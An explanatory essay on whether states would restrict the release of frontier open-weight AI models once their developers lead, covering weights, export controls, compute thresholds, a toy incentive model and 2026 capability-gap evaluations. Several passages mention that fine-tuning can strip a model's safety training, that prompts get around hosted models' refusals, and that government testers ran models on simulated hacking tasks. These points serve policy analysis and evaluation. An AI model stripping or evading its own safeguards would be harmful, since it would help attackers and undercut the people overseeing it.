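# Would governments restrict the release of frontier open-weight AI models?

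## What are open model weights, and what does it mean to control them?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer has posted its trained parameters online, so that anyone can download, copy and run it. The models behind the best-known AI products, such as ChatGPT and Claude, stay on servers their providers control, and people use them through a website or an app. Many capable models are open, however, and Chinese firms such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish most of the strong ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models on 3 December 2026, about three months behind the best closed ones. The best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier.

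Governments have mostly allowed open-weight releases. One prediction is that once a developer backed or supervised by a state reaches the frontier (the level of the world's best models at the time), the state will treat the developer's model as a strategic asset and limit the release of its weights. Whether this is right depends partly on what weights are, because that determines which kinds of control can work.

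### Weights, hosted access and open source

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how likely each possible next token is. The computation is mostly multiplication and addition, and the weights are the numbers that the model multiplies by. Training adjusts the weights automatically, over trillions of tokens of example text, until the predictions are good. The developer ends up with a set of large files containing the weights. The model consists of these files, the architecture (the plan of the computation), and some code to run it.

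Under hosted access, a developer keeps a model's files and sells its answers. The user sends a prompt to the provider's servers and gets a reply, and the provider can log the exchange, refuse the request, close the account or replace the model at any time. Other arrangements fall between hosted access and fully open release. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, described several in a 2024 report on open weights. For example, a developer can give the files only to vetted researchers, or release parts of the model in stages and watch for problems between stages.

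People often call open-weight models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* requires the parameters, the code that produced them, and information about the training data. Almost no developer meets this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe. A Swiss public consortium is a rare exception, having released weights, data and training code together. The difference matters a great deal to a scientist who wants to rebuild a model or check what went into it, but much less to a government worried about what the model can do, since the weights are enough to run it.

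### What a recipient can do with the files

The simplest use of open weights is to run the model on one's own or rented machines. A hospital or bank can then work with confidential records without sending them to the developer, which also means the developer can't see what anyone is using the model for.

Recipients can also change the model. Fine-tuning means continuing the training on new data, such as text in a language that the original training barely covered, and it costs far less than training a model from scratch. It can also remove safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but the results of that training are stored in the weights, so further training can undo them. Users of hosted models also get around refusals, as NTIA acknowledged, through clever prompts or the fine-tuning services that some providers sell, but a hosting provider can fix the weakness or ban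 the user. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary* that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose, and that standard evaluations often miss the damage.

A less obvious use is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek-AI (2026) described doing this in-house. The company trained separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained a single model to produce next-token probabilities close to theirs. Outsiders can also distil from a hosted model, but they usually see only the text of its replies and risk losing their accounts. Someone with the weights can see every probability and run as many queries as their hardware can handle.

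Finally, a recipient can pass the files on, altered or not. Developers attach licence terms to them. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, but a company that sells it as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement. Such terms probably bind large firms that have something to lose, but they do little to stop anyone else. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly forbade.

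### Why publication is final

In June 2026 the US government had Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models withdrawn over security concerns (Chen, 2026, *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model*). This was possible because Anthropic's customers did not hold the weights. When a provider switches off a hosted model, everyone using it loses access.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't cut off access to them. It can delete the files from Hugging Face, the site where most open models appear, but by then other people have copies on private disks and company servers, and any of them can share the files again. Some developers don't use a central site. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no single server to shut down. Graham Webster, a Stanford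 scholar of Chinese technology policy, writes in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that if Beijing ordered a withdrawal after release, firms might take models down from their main release platforms to comply formally, but this would have no practical effect.

So the useful time for a government to act is before release, and that time can be short. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November, so for twelve days the world knew what the model could do but nobody outside the company had the files. A government could also allow a release but demand a weaker model. Moonshot voluntarily did something similar when it removed cybersecurity data from the training. By its own measurements, the published version solved 81% of the problems on an internal security test, against 90.5% for a version without the restriction.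 That gap may not last, since a recipient with suitable data can try to train the ability back in.

After a model's release, a government can still target the next version or the hosts, meaning the platforms that distribute the files and the data centres that run them. Models age quickly, so blocking the next version leaves the world with a copy that falls further behind every month. The leverage hosts provide depends on the model's size, because a small model runs unseen on a laptop, while a very large one needs hardware found mostly in commercial data centres. NTIA made this point about legal tools such as takedown requests.

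### How to measure a model

A model's size can mean its total parameters, which are all the weights in the files, or its active parameters, which are the weights it uses for any one token. The two differ in most of the largest open models because these are "mixtures of experts", in which the developer divides much of the network into many sub-networks and the model uses only a few of them for each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion total parameters and about 104 billion active parameters.

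The total number of weights determines how much storage and memory the model needs. At two bytes per weight, 2.8 trillion weights take up 5.6 terabytes. Storing each weight in half a byte, a form of quantization, reduces that to 1.4 terabytes. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report, gives these figures and concludes that hardly anyone can run the model at home, even though anyone can download it.

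Active parameters determine how much arithmetic the model does, and from them one can estimate how much computing went into training it. Regulators care about this number because they can estimate it before a model is finished, and because models trained with more computing tend to be more capable. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition. The usual estimate is

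C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide by a research group that tracks AI models, explains the 6. To process one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per active weight, which makes 2. Training then runs backwards through the network to work out how each weight should change, and this costs about twice as much again, so 4 more.

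DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a convenient example because its developer published its number of active parameters (49 billion) and the amount of text used in pre-training, the long first phase of training on general text (33 trillion tokens).

C ≈ 6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using the model's 1.6 trillion total parameters by mistake would give about 3.2 × 10²⁶, more than thirty times too much.

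The correct answer is just under 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act can class a model as posing "systemic risk" and impose stricter duties. The model may still be over the threshold, because the estimate covers only pre-training, while the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the Act also count fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. The guidelines allow an error of 30% either way, which is enough to put this model over the threshold. They give the formula only for dense models, which use every weight for every token, so developers of mixture-of-experts models have to adapt it. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on one family of such models, does so by counting active parameters.

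Compute has a bigger weakness as a measure. Under the guidelines, a developer who distils a model doesn't have to count the compute used to train the original. A distilled model can therefore gain a good deal of ability from a much larger one and still have a low compute count.

### The vocabulary of export control

Export-control law is the most obvious tool for a state that wants to keep weights at home. A controlled item is a good, a piece of software or a body of technical knowledge that a government has put on a list. Listing an item usually means that the exporter needs a licence, which is the government's permission to send it to a particular foreign country or person. (The licence that Moonshot attaches to its model is unrelated; it is a private contract about use.) A prohibition is stricter, because the exporter can't get permission at all. China's main list makes this distinction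 in its title, the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Licences range from routine to almost impossible to get, and China's 2026 draft rules provide for near-immediate approval of some exports, including open-source release.

Under US law, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States makes a "deemed export", and may need a licence as if it had sent the material overseas. At an AI laboratory with international staff, this rule could determine which employees may open which files.

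Export controls assume that the exporter knows the recipient, but someone who posts weights on a public website sends them to every country at once. US rules have generally left published material outside the controls. When the Biden administration put certain advanced model weights on the US control list in January 2025, the rule covered closed weights, which companies were already guarding. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, points out that the rule excluded weights that developers had made public.

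### What counts as a state-backed developer

"State-backed" can describe very different relationships, and the prediction is easier to believe for some than for others.

If the developer is a state laboratory, the government owns the weights and can restrict them without a law, because officials can decide not to publish them. Among open developers, the Swiss consortium is the closest to a state laboratory. It trained its model on public supercomputers and then released everything, but the model was far from the frontier, so its release doesn't test the prediction.

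A state-funded firm is a company with its own management that depends on public money, through grants, subsidised computing or a government shareholding. The state can make secrecy a condition of the funding, but the firm can refuse if it can find support elsewhere.

Some developers are private firms that a government can direct. Moonshot, for example, is backed by the Chinese technology companies Alibaba and Tencent and has its own commercial reasons to publish. Predicting that a government will restrict such a firm's releases means predicting that the state will overrule the company and has the legal power or informal influence to do so. Webster thinks Beijing already has the regulatory power, and takes its failure to use it as of mid-2026 as a sign that officials weren't worried enough. The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos suggests that Washington can direct private firms too.

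This last type also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because private firms close models for their own reasons too. In spring 2026 Alibaba kept its best model proprietary for the first time, and some observers wondered if the government was behind it. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing theirs afterwards, which Transpacifica took as a sign of company strategy. A closed model supports the prediction only if there is some evidence that a state wanted it closed.

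### Three different restrictions

News coverage tends to conflate several measures a government might take. The prediction is mainly about one of them, a ban on publication, which would stop the developer from posting the weights for anyone, including domestic users.

Restricting foreign access is narrower, since domestic users keep the model. A company that hosts its model can do this fairly easily by blocking foreign accounts. The restriction hardly works for openly published weights, because anyone can download them and any domestic user can forward the files abroad. A state that wants only its own companies to have the weights must give up open publication and have the files given to named recipients under contract. In 2026, Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had met AI companies to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including open ones. For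 the open models, this would have meant either publishing a weakened version or not publishing at all.

A government can also forbid its agencies or companies to use weights published abroad, perhaps because it fears hidden flaws or dependence on a rival. A country with no frontier developers can do this, so even a strict ban is not evidence that governments restrict the release of their own countries' best models.

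## Why would a state stop publishing models once it leads?

When a country's developers are behind, publishing their models' weights does little to help its rivals, which already have better models. Once those developers lead, publishing gives every rival the best model in the world, which is the main reason to expect governments to restrict open releases at the frontier.

### The argument

A trailing developer can use open weights to reach people who would otherwise ignore it. Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the research institute Ai2, writes in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that Chinese laboratories first published their models because they needed adoption, attention and feedback. They also had too few chips to serve large numbers of users themselves, and open weights let other companies run the models for them. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers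 three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand exceeded its computing capacity.

Openness also makes a foreign developer easier to trust, because the developer can't cut users off. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on the Hugging Face platform. Luong argued that wide use leads to faster improvement, which attracts more users.

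In return, the follower gives away little. Rivals may learn some engineering from a trailing model, but they already have a stronger one.

A leading state that publishes its best model immediately loses its lead over everyone with enough hardware to run it. Lambert supports open weights but thinks publishing a model that no other model matches would be seriously risky. He would rather the best models stay closed and similar open ones follow several months later.

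How much a government cares about a lead depends on what the model can do. Few officials would worry about a rival getting a model that writes better marketing copy. But a model that finds unknown flaws in software, breaks codes or helps design weapons is a security asset, because the state and its adversaries can use it against each other.

For the argument to hold, a government must also be able to stop the release and choose to do so. Jordan Schneider, in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, gives a reason to think security officials would win a debate in Beijing over whether to do so. The benefits of openness, such as good publicity and weaker Western AI firms, are spread thinly across the government, while the harms fall on the security services, which don't want everyone else to have good hacking tools.

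### Who made it first

Parts of the argument are about a decade old. The philosopher Nick Bostrom began analysing whether openness in AI was good for the world in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016). In later slides, Bostrom (2017) made the argument's central point, that openness narrows the gap between the leading developer and its nearest follower. He put the gap, with question marks, at a couple of years when openness is low, a few months when it is high, and none when it is complete. He was writing about developers in general and didn't predict what a particular government would do.

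According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), the Biden administration asked AI firms to secure their weights in 2023, and by 2024 proposals to prohibit the release of sufficiently powerful models were circulating widely. Those proposals were mostly about the models' danger, regardless of who was ahead.

In December 2024, just after DeepSeek beat OpenAI's o1-preview on a mathematics test by 52.5% to 44.6%, an article in The Diplomat argued that Beijing had left AI developers fairly free while it thought China was far behind, and that sharing models had helped Chinese laboratories catch up. The article said that a leading Chinese model could change this, especially since the Communist Party had recently listed rogue AI among the serious threats to the country, and predicted more intervention. *When the Have-Nots Become the Haves*, published by the media outlet Techstrong TV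 in 2026, claimed more bluntly that countries without a leading model open what they have, while countries with one hoard it.

Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that since January 2025 observers have expected Beijing to close the ecosystem, yet open releases have continued. He compares these observers to the American scholars who spent decades asking when a richer China would become a democracy. The comparison is a fair warning, but it doesn't refute the argument that a state would stop publishing models once it leads, because no Chinese model had taken a clear overall lead in that time.

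By July 2026, ChinaTalk's writers had estimated the odds of restrictions on a Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which Anthropic had at first given only to trusted organisations because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. They considered an ordinary open release, a staged release that starts with ministries and large companies, and a lock-down that keeps the model inside the state. Schneider put the combined probability of the two restrictive outcomes at 80%, while two colleagues put it at 65% and 55%. Another colleague, Irene Zhang, thought the lock-down was the most likely outcome, at 45%.

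### A worked example

A small model shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose a government scores a release in arbitrary points:

net benefit = D − s − v × max(L, 0)

D is the gain from adoption, s the harm from misuse, v the value of one month's lead and L the lead in months. The term max(L, 0) equals L when the country is ahead and zero when it is level or behind, since a country without a lead has none to give away.

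If D = 10, s = 2 and v = 4, a country that is behind gains 10 − 2 = 8 points by publishing. A country with a one-month lead gains 4, one with a two-month lead gains nothing, and one with a three-month lead loses 4. The break-even lead is (D − s) / v, which here is two months.

But the misuse cost won't stay at 2. A model that can barely write a working program adds little to what criminals can already do, while one that can carry out a cyberattack by itself may add a lot. The table keeps D and v fixed and raises s.

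| Lead | s = 2 | s = 6 | s = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind or level | 8 | 4 | −2 |
| 1 month | 4 | 0 | −6 |
| 2 months | 0 | −4 | −10 |
| 3 months | −4 | −8 | −14 |

When the harm from misuse, s, is 6, the break-even lead falls to one month. At s = 12 the government loses by publishing even when its developers trail, so a state may restrict releases before it leads. This can happen because the lead, L, is measured against the best model a rival has, open or closed, while s depends on what the public could already download. Publishing the third-best model in the world can therefore still give criminals a more dangerous model than any they could get before.

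There are signs of this in China. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that Chinese officials treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant concern while China's models lagged, and have taken it more seriously as those models approached the frontier. How much harm an open release would do is disputed. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gave a 10% chance that people would regret the release of Kimi K3's weights and about a 2% chance that it would prove a serious mistake. Lambert thought that even an open release of Mythos would do relatively minor harm.

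Whether a state leads also depends on which rival it is compared with. China can trail the United States and still be ahead of everyone else. In one of ChinaTalk's scenarios, Beijing believes it is better at hacking than anyone except the US National Security Agency (NSA). It would lose that advantage over dozens of countries if it released its models openly.

D may not be constant either, because it should count only what publishing adds beyond selling hosted access. A follower with few chips and a second-best product would earn little from hosted access, so its D is large. A leader can charge for access to the best model in the world, which makes its D smaller and brings the break-even point closer. But the best model would also attract the most users if it were free, which would raise D. All these numbers are invented, so they can't be used to predict when a government would act. The calculation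 does show that a growing lead and growing capability both push towards restriction, and that either can be enough.

### Do governments see models this way?

The US government has restricted access to some AI models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Mythos and Fable or give any foreign person access to them, so Anthropic withdrew both models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In its letter, the department said it was worried that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* adds that OpenAI had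 delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

American spy agencies also want the models for themselves. By mid-2025 all of them were using products from the leading laboratories, and the Pentagon had awarded four developers contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* quotes a July 2026 Reuters report that Chinese leaders had begun to treat cutting-edge AI as "a critical national asset that needs controls".

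Codebreaking is perhaps the clearest example of an ability that states would want to keep to themselves. In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and to improve an attack on a reduced form of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained that neither result affected systems in use.

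The findings that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 were more serious. The companies said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they had always been there. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reports that they had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*.

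The NSA had asked both companies to go further and pause such research, or to do it only in small teams that coordinated closely with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, a summary of press reports. The companies appeared to be continuing the research, and argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

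This episode is good evidence that a government will treat such a model as a security matter before the public knows what it can do. The same officials would very likely worry about a plan to post the weights online, but neither company publishes the weights of its best models, so there was no release to forbid. US agencies also responded defensively on 2 December by calling for a faster move to newer encryption standards, which don't have these weaknesses. Once most systems have moved, the ability to break the old standards will be worth less to spies and criminals, so both v and s will fall. A government that expects this might delay a release rather than forbid it permanently.

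### Why a leader might keep publishing

Influence abroad is the most obvious reason to keep publishing. On the Trivium China Podcast, Kendra Schaefer, who researches Chinese technology policy, said that customers all over the world want cheap AI they can control, and that few suppliers outside China are competitive. She thinks a permanent export ban on open models would give up the most momentum China has ever had in technology. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University similarly sees an attempt to create a lasting market for Chinese technology, according to UDN's *德媒：中國宣揚開放普惠 與美競逐AI治理主導權* (2026), which cites Deutsche Welle. *The Once and Future Kimi*, from the newsletter State of the Future, concludes that a lock-down is unlikely because governments don't shut down things that are working.

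This reasoning can also apply to a country that leads. The United States leads, and State of AI's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* notes that its AI Action Plan also describes open models as strategic. But in the worked example, a country with a three-month lead and a misuse cost of 2 would need an adoption gain above 14 to justify publishing. A leader would therefore have to value influence much more than a follower does to keep publishing.

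A ban would also hurt domestic companies. Luong argues that sharing models lets Chinese laboratories work close to the frontier despite their shortage of computing power, since each can build on what the others publish. Giving the models only to selected firms would leave out smaller ones, and officials would have to guess who would do something useful with the models. The harm would be smaller for a government content to back one national champion, as in ChinaTalk's lock-down scenario.

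A developer that keeps its best model closed can lose users to a competitor that publishes a similar one, so a government that wanted models kept closed would have to restrict every developer. But competition can also lead firms to close their models without a government order. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, later revised) treats openness as a business decision whose value depends on a developer's competitive position. Meta, long the best-known American publisher of weights, offered its 2026 model Muse Spark only through its own apps and programming interface. OpenAI, by contrast, added open models to its range while keeping its flagships closed.

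Alibaba's case shows how hard it is to tell these motives apart. After its closed release in the spring of 2026, the company promised open weights for Qwen 3.8. Webster attributes the closed release to business reasons, noting that a large cloud company can serve users itself and sell them other things. Mowshowitz thinks Alibaba returned to open weights because its models weren't good enough to sell closed. The Strategist says it did so because Xi Jinping had just called for openness.

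Xi made the most prominent official commitment to open-source AI in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. The English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (Xi, 2026), calls AI a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Xi also opposed stretching the idea of national security too far in AI. The same day, vice-minister Ke Jixin said China would provide open-source, high-performance models to the world, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026).

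Lambert took Xi's Shanghai speech as a direct commitment to open models, but Xi also called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, and ended with the need to prevent a loss of control. Webster sees this as an old formula, that China must have both development and security, and thinks the government hasn't decided how to balance them. The Strategist points out that the Chinese phrase translated as "open source" dates from 2017, before modern chatbots, and that state media have used it for data sets and chip designs as well as models. Neither Xi nor Ke promised to publish the most capable models. Schneider recalls that Xi's 2017 speech in Davos presented China as a counterweight to Trump's tariffs, and that a campaign of economic coercion followed. The Shanghai speech probably makes a blanket ban more embarrassing, but Beijing could hold back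 a few frontier models without contradicting it.

A reversal would also reduce users' trust. The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos gave foreign customers a reason to distrust hosted products, and Z.ai released a large open model the next day. That July, a coalition of developers and cloud firms argued that open weights protect customers from being locked in to one supplier. After a clampdown, people who had chosen Chinese models to avoid lock-in would have to wonder whether the next version would be open. Users who expect a clampdown may hesitate to build on these models, which reduces the gain from adoption before any restriction exists.

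Finally, a government worried about misuse has milder options than a ban. Webster mentions keeping dangerous information out of the training data and training models to refuse harmful requests. He adds that a country slightly behind can watch what goes wrong in America and act before its own models reach that point. In the worked example, suppose such measures cut the points lost to misuse from 12 to 6 and the points gained from adoption from 10 to 9. Publishing while behind then gains 3 points instead of losing 2. It is unclear how well the measures would hold up once outsiders can retrain the model.

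### Do open weights discourage investment at the frontier?

A leading country might also dislike open models because they hurt its own companies. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, made this case in a post on 17 July 2026 that Mowshowitz reproduced in full. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI progress, because they deter capital spending. Lambert agrees that they deter spending. He explains that the leading laboratories can charge less when a free model is nearly as good as theirs, so they have less profit to reinvest, and investors, expecting lower profits, provide less money. Ball feared "full AI communism", in which private firms would stop funding frontier models and the state would take over. Lambert thinks society gains overall, since AI spreads more widely and power is less concentrated.

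In *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics, a research organisation, replied that both claims misunderstand markets. Stout writes that "a commodity is not communism." The free operating system Linux does much of what Windows does, and profits moved to other products as companies built Android and much of the cloud industry on Linux. Stout also argues that Ball can't hold both that the frontier is very valuable and that open models will destroy the investment behind it. If customers keep paying for frontier abilities, free models are little threat, and if they switch, they have decided that the extra ability isn't worth the price.

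The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a laboratory can sell its best model for both hard research and routine office work. If free models take the office work, the best model can still be valuable to research customers but bring in too little to pay for the next training run. Stout argues more convincingly that publication need not lead to state provision, since private companies have long paid for open-source software that helps them sell something else.

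Ball and Stout were mainly discussing what is good for the market, but their disagreement affects the argument about states' incentives. If Ball is right, a follower has an extra reason to publish, because doing so weakens the leader's companies, and a leader has an extra reason not to. If Stout is right, these effects are small and the argument rests mainly on security. Ball doesn't think Beijing reasons this carefully. He was surprised that it still allowed open-weight releases, and attributed this mostly to officials not grasping how powerful AI would become. In 2024 he wrote that frontier AI might one day be too dangerous to release openly. By July 2026 he thought that day was approaching, and expected governments to tolerate much less risk than he would.

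### What each side predicts

If a state restricts publication because it leads, the restrictions should begin as its models take the lead and should cover those models first, leaving older and smaller ones open. The strongest evidence for this would be a developer that had promised to publish its models' weights but stopped because officials told it to. A Chinese model that stayed clearly ahead for several months, with its weights online and no official interference, would be strong evidence against it.

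If governments restrict models because of danger rather than to protect a lead, rank matters less. Officials would step in after a serious incident or when tests showed a new ability, even if foreign models were better. The two motives predict different treatment of a model that leads in general but is weak at hacking, and of a trailing model that is unusually good at it. A government protecting a lead would probably keep the first closed but could allow the second to be released. A government worried about misuse could release the first but would probably keep the second closed.

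Those who stress adoption expect Beijing to keep approving open releases of frontier models and manage the risks by testing and modifying them. They would be wrong if Chinese officials blocked a popular series of models while foreign demand for it was still growing.

If companies closed their models for commercial reasons, the pattern would be more uneven, because those with plenty of computing power and paying customers would close while poorer ones kept publishing. Foreign sales help to identify the motive, since a firm that closes a model to make money will sell hosted access to as many foreigners as it can, while a government guarding a strategic asset would want to limit that access too.

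If Ball is right about the economics, investment in frontier training will weaken as open models get closer to the frontier, particularly at firms that depend on selling access. Stout would expect investment to continue, with more of the profit going to companies that build products on the models.

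## How close are Chinese and other open models to the frontier?

The prediction can't be tested until a state-backed developer reaches the frontier. The best candidates are Chinese. They came closest in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped a coding leaderboard and ranked third on a broad index of ability. By December the best open-weight model was roughly three to nine months behind the best closed one, depending on who measured the gap and how.

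### How to measure the gap

Models have uneven abilities, so evaluators combine many tests into one score. Epoch AI maintains one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, publishes another. In *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), it gave the two best open models of April 2026 a score of 54, six points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

A gap in points is hard to interpret, so people convert it to months, but the result depends on the method. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index when it came out in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4. Epoch AI calculated that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate the 7.8-point gap equals nearly seven months. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed Kimi K2.6's score only five months before Kimi K2.6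 came out. The two methods give different results because the best score rises in jumps. The error ranges of Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro also overlap.

Comparisons over longer periods are also difficult because the tests change. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that each benchmark is a product of its era, so one fixed set of tests misrepresents older or newer models. Evaluators therefore change their tests, but then scores from before and after the change aren't comparable. Kimi K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index in July. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was no worse a model but scored only 47 in November, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis had changed its method, and Chinese models did slightly worse on some of the added tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall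 behind*.

Raschka used a separate index designed for comparisons over time. He measured the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open model's score to the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3's lag was 95 days, including the 11 days between Moonshot's launch of hosted access and its release of the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on release and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the lag grows every day until a better open model appears. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in 2024, so open models haven't been steadily catching up. Raschka's method ignores unreleased models, and the leading American companies have some that are stronger than anything they sell.

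Leaderboards based on user preferences measure something else. On Arena, the best known, people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and their votes produce a rating like those in chess. Kimi K3 had 1,679 points for front-end coding, which means building the visible part of a website, against 1,631 for Anthropic's Fable 5, as Forkast reported. A 48-point lead implies that voters would prefer K3's work about 57% of the time:

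1 / (1 + 10^(−48/400)) ≈ 0.57

Voters can easily see whether a page looks good, but they are less likely to notice that its code is insecure or hard to maintain.

### What government testers found

Government institutes focus on abilities that worry security officials, and they can use tests that developers haven't seen. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the American frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). In July, CAISI (2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a December 2025 model overall and a February 2026 model at hacking.

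In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It tested them on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated company networks. AISI thought its tests slightly underestimated the open models because it hadn't tuned its setup to get the best out of them. It also warned that the results didn't show whether open models would match the large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

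By October the best open model at hacking was GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed it level with closed models from six to seven months earlier.

| Date (2026) | Evaluator | Open model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 |
| May | Epoch AI | Best since January | Overall | 4 on average |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
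| July | AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| October | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| 3 December | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | About 3 |

Epoch AI found that open models trailed the frontier by an average of four months, up from the three months it had found in October 2025. At the high end, Tom's Hardware reported in late November that the gap could grow to nine months.

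### Kimi K3

Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published all 2.8 trillion parameters on 27 July, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Within a day of the launch, K3 replaced Fable 5 at the top of the front-end leaderboard, the first Chinese model to do so, according to The Wire China (2026).

K3 trailed both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's index. Even on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). K3 had more factual knowledge than K2.6 but was worse at declining to answer when it lacked the knowledge, and its hallucination rate rose from 39% to 51% (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

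Moonshot's K3 also did well on a test that is harder to train for than public ones. Artificial Analysis gave it office work based on private files, and only Fable 5 did better. K3 took nearly an hour per task, though, and cost more to run than Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

K3 was much further behind at hacking. The American and British institutes tested it together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after its launch. On 41 tasks involving known browser flaws, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models did on about 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts but reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

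The institutes had switched off the closed American models' safeguards to see the most they could do. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. An ordinary criminal would still face the American models' safeguards, so the gap between what he could get from them and from K3 was probably smaller than these scores suggest.

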